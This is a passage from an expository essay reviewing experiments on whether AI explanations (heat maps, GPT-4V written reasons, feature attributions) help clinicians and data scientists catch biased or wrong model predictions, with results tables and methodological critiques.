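In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment to test whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was due to see three predictions from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps as explanations.

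In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Clinicians knew enough about pneumonia to object.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
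|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost to the biased model, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps still did much worse than clinicians without any AI. If these estimates held elsewhere, AI with heat maps would lower accuracy overall once more than about a third of its predictions came from biased models.

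A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. A clinician who sees a highlighted shoulder has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age is driving the diagnosis. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

### Written explanations for patients and doctors

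Explanations in ordinary language are easier to follow, which may make them easier to believe. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of help with diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI, 2026) reports that the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

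| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of correct predictions and the harm of wrong ones, and written reasons had the largest effect on both. Written reasons also gave the largest average improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the AI was right on about five in six images. If the effects stayed the same size, written reasons would be worse than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. People became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

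The written reasons used dermatologists' criteria. For a harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a reader who checked this explanation against textbook medicine would have found no conflict, even though the diagnosis was wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

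In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the skin disease themselves instead of choosing between two answers. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because doctors who are right about only one case in nine can't become much less accurate. The team counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Each doctor saw two or three such cases on average. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right each time would still be counted as deferential about three times in four. The measure therefore partly reflects ability, which may also explain why deferential participants had lower scores before they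 saw the AI.

Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. That fits the difference between students and doctors, but it can't explain why the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did so badly with a biased model. Their accuracy started at 73%, so it could fall much further.

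Other studies have found modest benefits from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance. These averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong, which is when an expert's objection is most valuable.

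### Advice that the patients' outcomes contradicted

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested advice that came without an explanation. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

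The patients' labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
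|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, which would mean six or seven fewer recoveries on average. For the other group, it would mean one or two fewer.

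In the second experiment, small samples can't fully explain the high ratings. A physician who combined the results from all 60 patients would typically have estimated an effect near zero, with a standard error of about 12 points. But the physicians made the evidence harder to interpret by leaving only six or seven of the patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had few untreated patients for comparison. The label influenced who got the drug, much as hospital care affected the pneumonia records.

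Deferring to the AI was also more reasonable here than in an ordinary clinic. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of it to check the labels against, and nobody had told them that the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been following a sensible habit of trusting established protocols. The experiment shows that the labels changed what physicians believed about the two groups, despite their general knowledge of medicine. It had no group without labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed to the belief that a useless drug worked.

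### Choosing between explanations

People may respond to an explanation simply because there is one. To test this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter gave some participants random feature importances as a placebo (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, 2020). The 796 participants, recruited online, saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in practice, so guessing would be right half the time. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, but the test used only New York listings.

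| Explanation | 19 features, no gaps | 27 features, some missing values | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Random numbers, used as a placebo, did about as well overall as the weights of two simple linear models. Participants shown random numbers chose correctly 60.2% of the time. The error figures on the screen may explain this, since choosing the model with the lower displayed error would have been right in six of ten comparisons. SHAP values beat the placebo by about nine points on the larger feature set and three on the smaller one, so their content helped in one setting. The participants were novices and needed no specialist knowledge, but the experiment shows why a study of explanations needs a placebo. Without one,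 an accuracy of 69.5% would look like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing.

Professionals who work with explanations every day also lack a reliable way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said that they often met disagreements between methods explaining the same prediction. Most looked at which features came top, their order and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods couldn't be compared directly. The team turned these habits into several scores, of which the simplest is

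feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If one method's top three reasons for refusing a loan are income, bankruptcy and age, and another's are bankruptcy, income and number of credit cards, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position, is zero.

The team then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. An earlier interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. The model and its prediction were the same in both cases, and the interviewee was judging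 them by whether the explanation matched expectations.

A better approach is to find out where the conflict comes from. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes system failures from user failures, such as drawing a wrong inference from a sound explanation. System failures include misleading explanations, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful to the model, and three kinds of contradiction. Competing explanations contradict themselves, unstable ones change between similar cases, and incompatible ones come from different methods and conflict with each other.

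Bove and colleagues recommend checking an explanation's faithfulness first, partly because developers can do this without users. Checking first also protects against confirmation bias, since experts who have already seen an explanation may want to test it only if they dislike it.

### Writing down expectations first

People can often find a reason for a surprising result after they see it, as the doctors did when they heard the asthma rule. A simple remedy is to have experts write down what they expect before they see the model's answer, which at least keeps a record of the original disagreement.

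Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of participants who deferred to it by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among doctors who received written reasons. In the 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. In the published abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they write more cautiously that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

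In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had rated as likely to deteriorate. The clinicians ranked the five features they thought most important, then could revise the ranking after each of three explanations. On average they changed 0.68 rankings per explanation, and they reported more trust in the model.

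The method can show that a clinician changed their mind, but not whether the change was an improvement, because Brown and colleagues didn't include deliberately wrong explanations. The low figure is also hard to interpret. The form was prefilled with the clinician's previous ranking, so leaving it unchanged was the easiest choice, and some explanations may have agreed with that ranking.

### Testing a belief about the model

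Cinà and colleagues propose using a formal test, instead of the reader's impression, to judge what an explanation means. In their example, a clinician sees heat maps that highlight fat in the liver and assumes the model has learned to recognise fatty liver, because a doctor would. But the model may have learned something else about the same region. They use the term "semantic match" for agreement between what an explanation represents and the concept a person reads into it.

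The analyst first writes the belief as a rule, "if A, then B", where A describes the cases and B describes what the explanation should look like. For example, if a road photograph contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution should fall on the crossing. The basic score is

validity = P(the explanation meets B, given that the case meets A)

If 60 of 100 such photographs pass, validity is 0.6. For the additive pneumonia model, the belief "if a patient has asthma, the asthma term raises the risk score" has a validity of 0 because the term is negative for every patient with asthma.

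Under a sharp cut-off, a photograph with 79% of its attribution on the crossing counts the same as one with 5%. Cinà and colleagues therefore add two measures. The first is the median distance of the other explanations from one that satisfies the rule, and a small median means the model behaves consistently. The second is an AUC that measures how well that distance separates the cases that satisfy the rule from those that don't.

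The team tested the method on tables, images and text, but not on users, so nobody knows whether it reduces confirmation bias in practice. An analyst could still test only beliefs that are likely to pass, or lower the cut-off until they do. The test also does not check whether the explanations are faithful to the model, so an unfaithful heat map can get a high validity score if it consistently matches the analyst's expectations.

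### Domain knowledge as the last check

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for comparing several explanations of one random forest. The program extracts if-then rules from the trees, calculates attributions with LIME and two versions of SHAP, and shows them together for each range of a feature's values. Users look for conflicts between the methods, resolve the conflicts with domain knowledge, and then revise the data, the rules or the choice of explanation method.

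Three specialists tried the program and found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions. Three people's opinions aren't enough to show that the program helps people make better decisions.

Its last step is also risky, because domain knowledge can't show which method describes the forest correctly. An expert who drops LIME because its answer looks wrong is doing what the interviewee did with the bankruptcy explanation. The program would be safer if users had to settle conflicts between methods by testing the model, and used domain knowledge only to judge the pattern that remained.

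### Whether expert review can settle a conflict

Expert review alone can't be relied on to settle these conflicts. Clinicians followed a biased model even when heat maps showed that it relied on irrelevant evidence, physicians believed labels that were contradicted by their own patients' recoveries, and data scientists had no consistent way to choose between explanations. Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong advice, but the clearest evidence comes from a task that experts usually got wrong without help.

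Experts may be better at reviewing a whole model than single predictions. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule saw a statement about every asthmatic, with no patient waiting for a diagnosis. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw at most three biased predictions, each mixed in with the details of a different patient, so they had little chance to notice that the predictions depended on age. Many would probably have questioned a curve showing that predicted pneumonia risk jumped at age 80.

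None of these experiments tested that directly. A fair test would give specialists a list of patterns from a model, including surprising ones that had held up in independent data and familiar ones that had not. If the list had neither kind, a reviewer could get a perfect score by accepting every familiar pattern and rejecting every surprising one.
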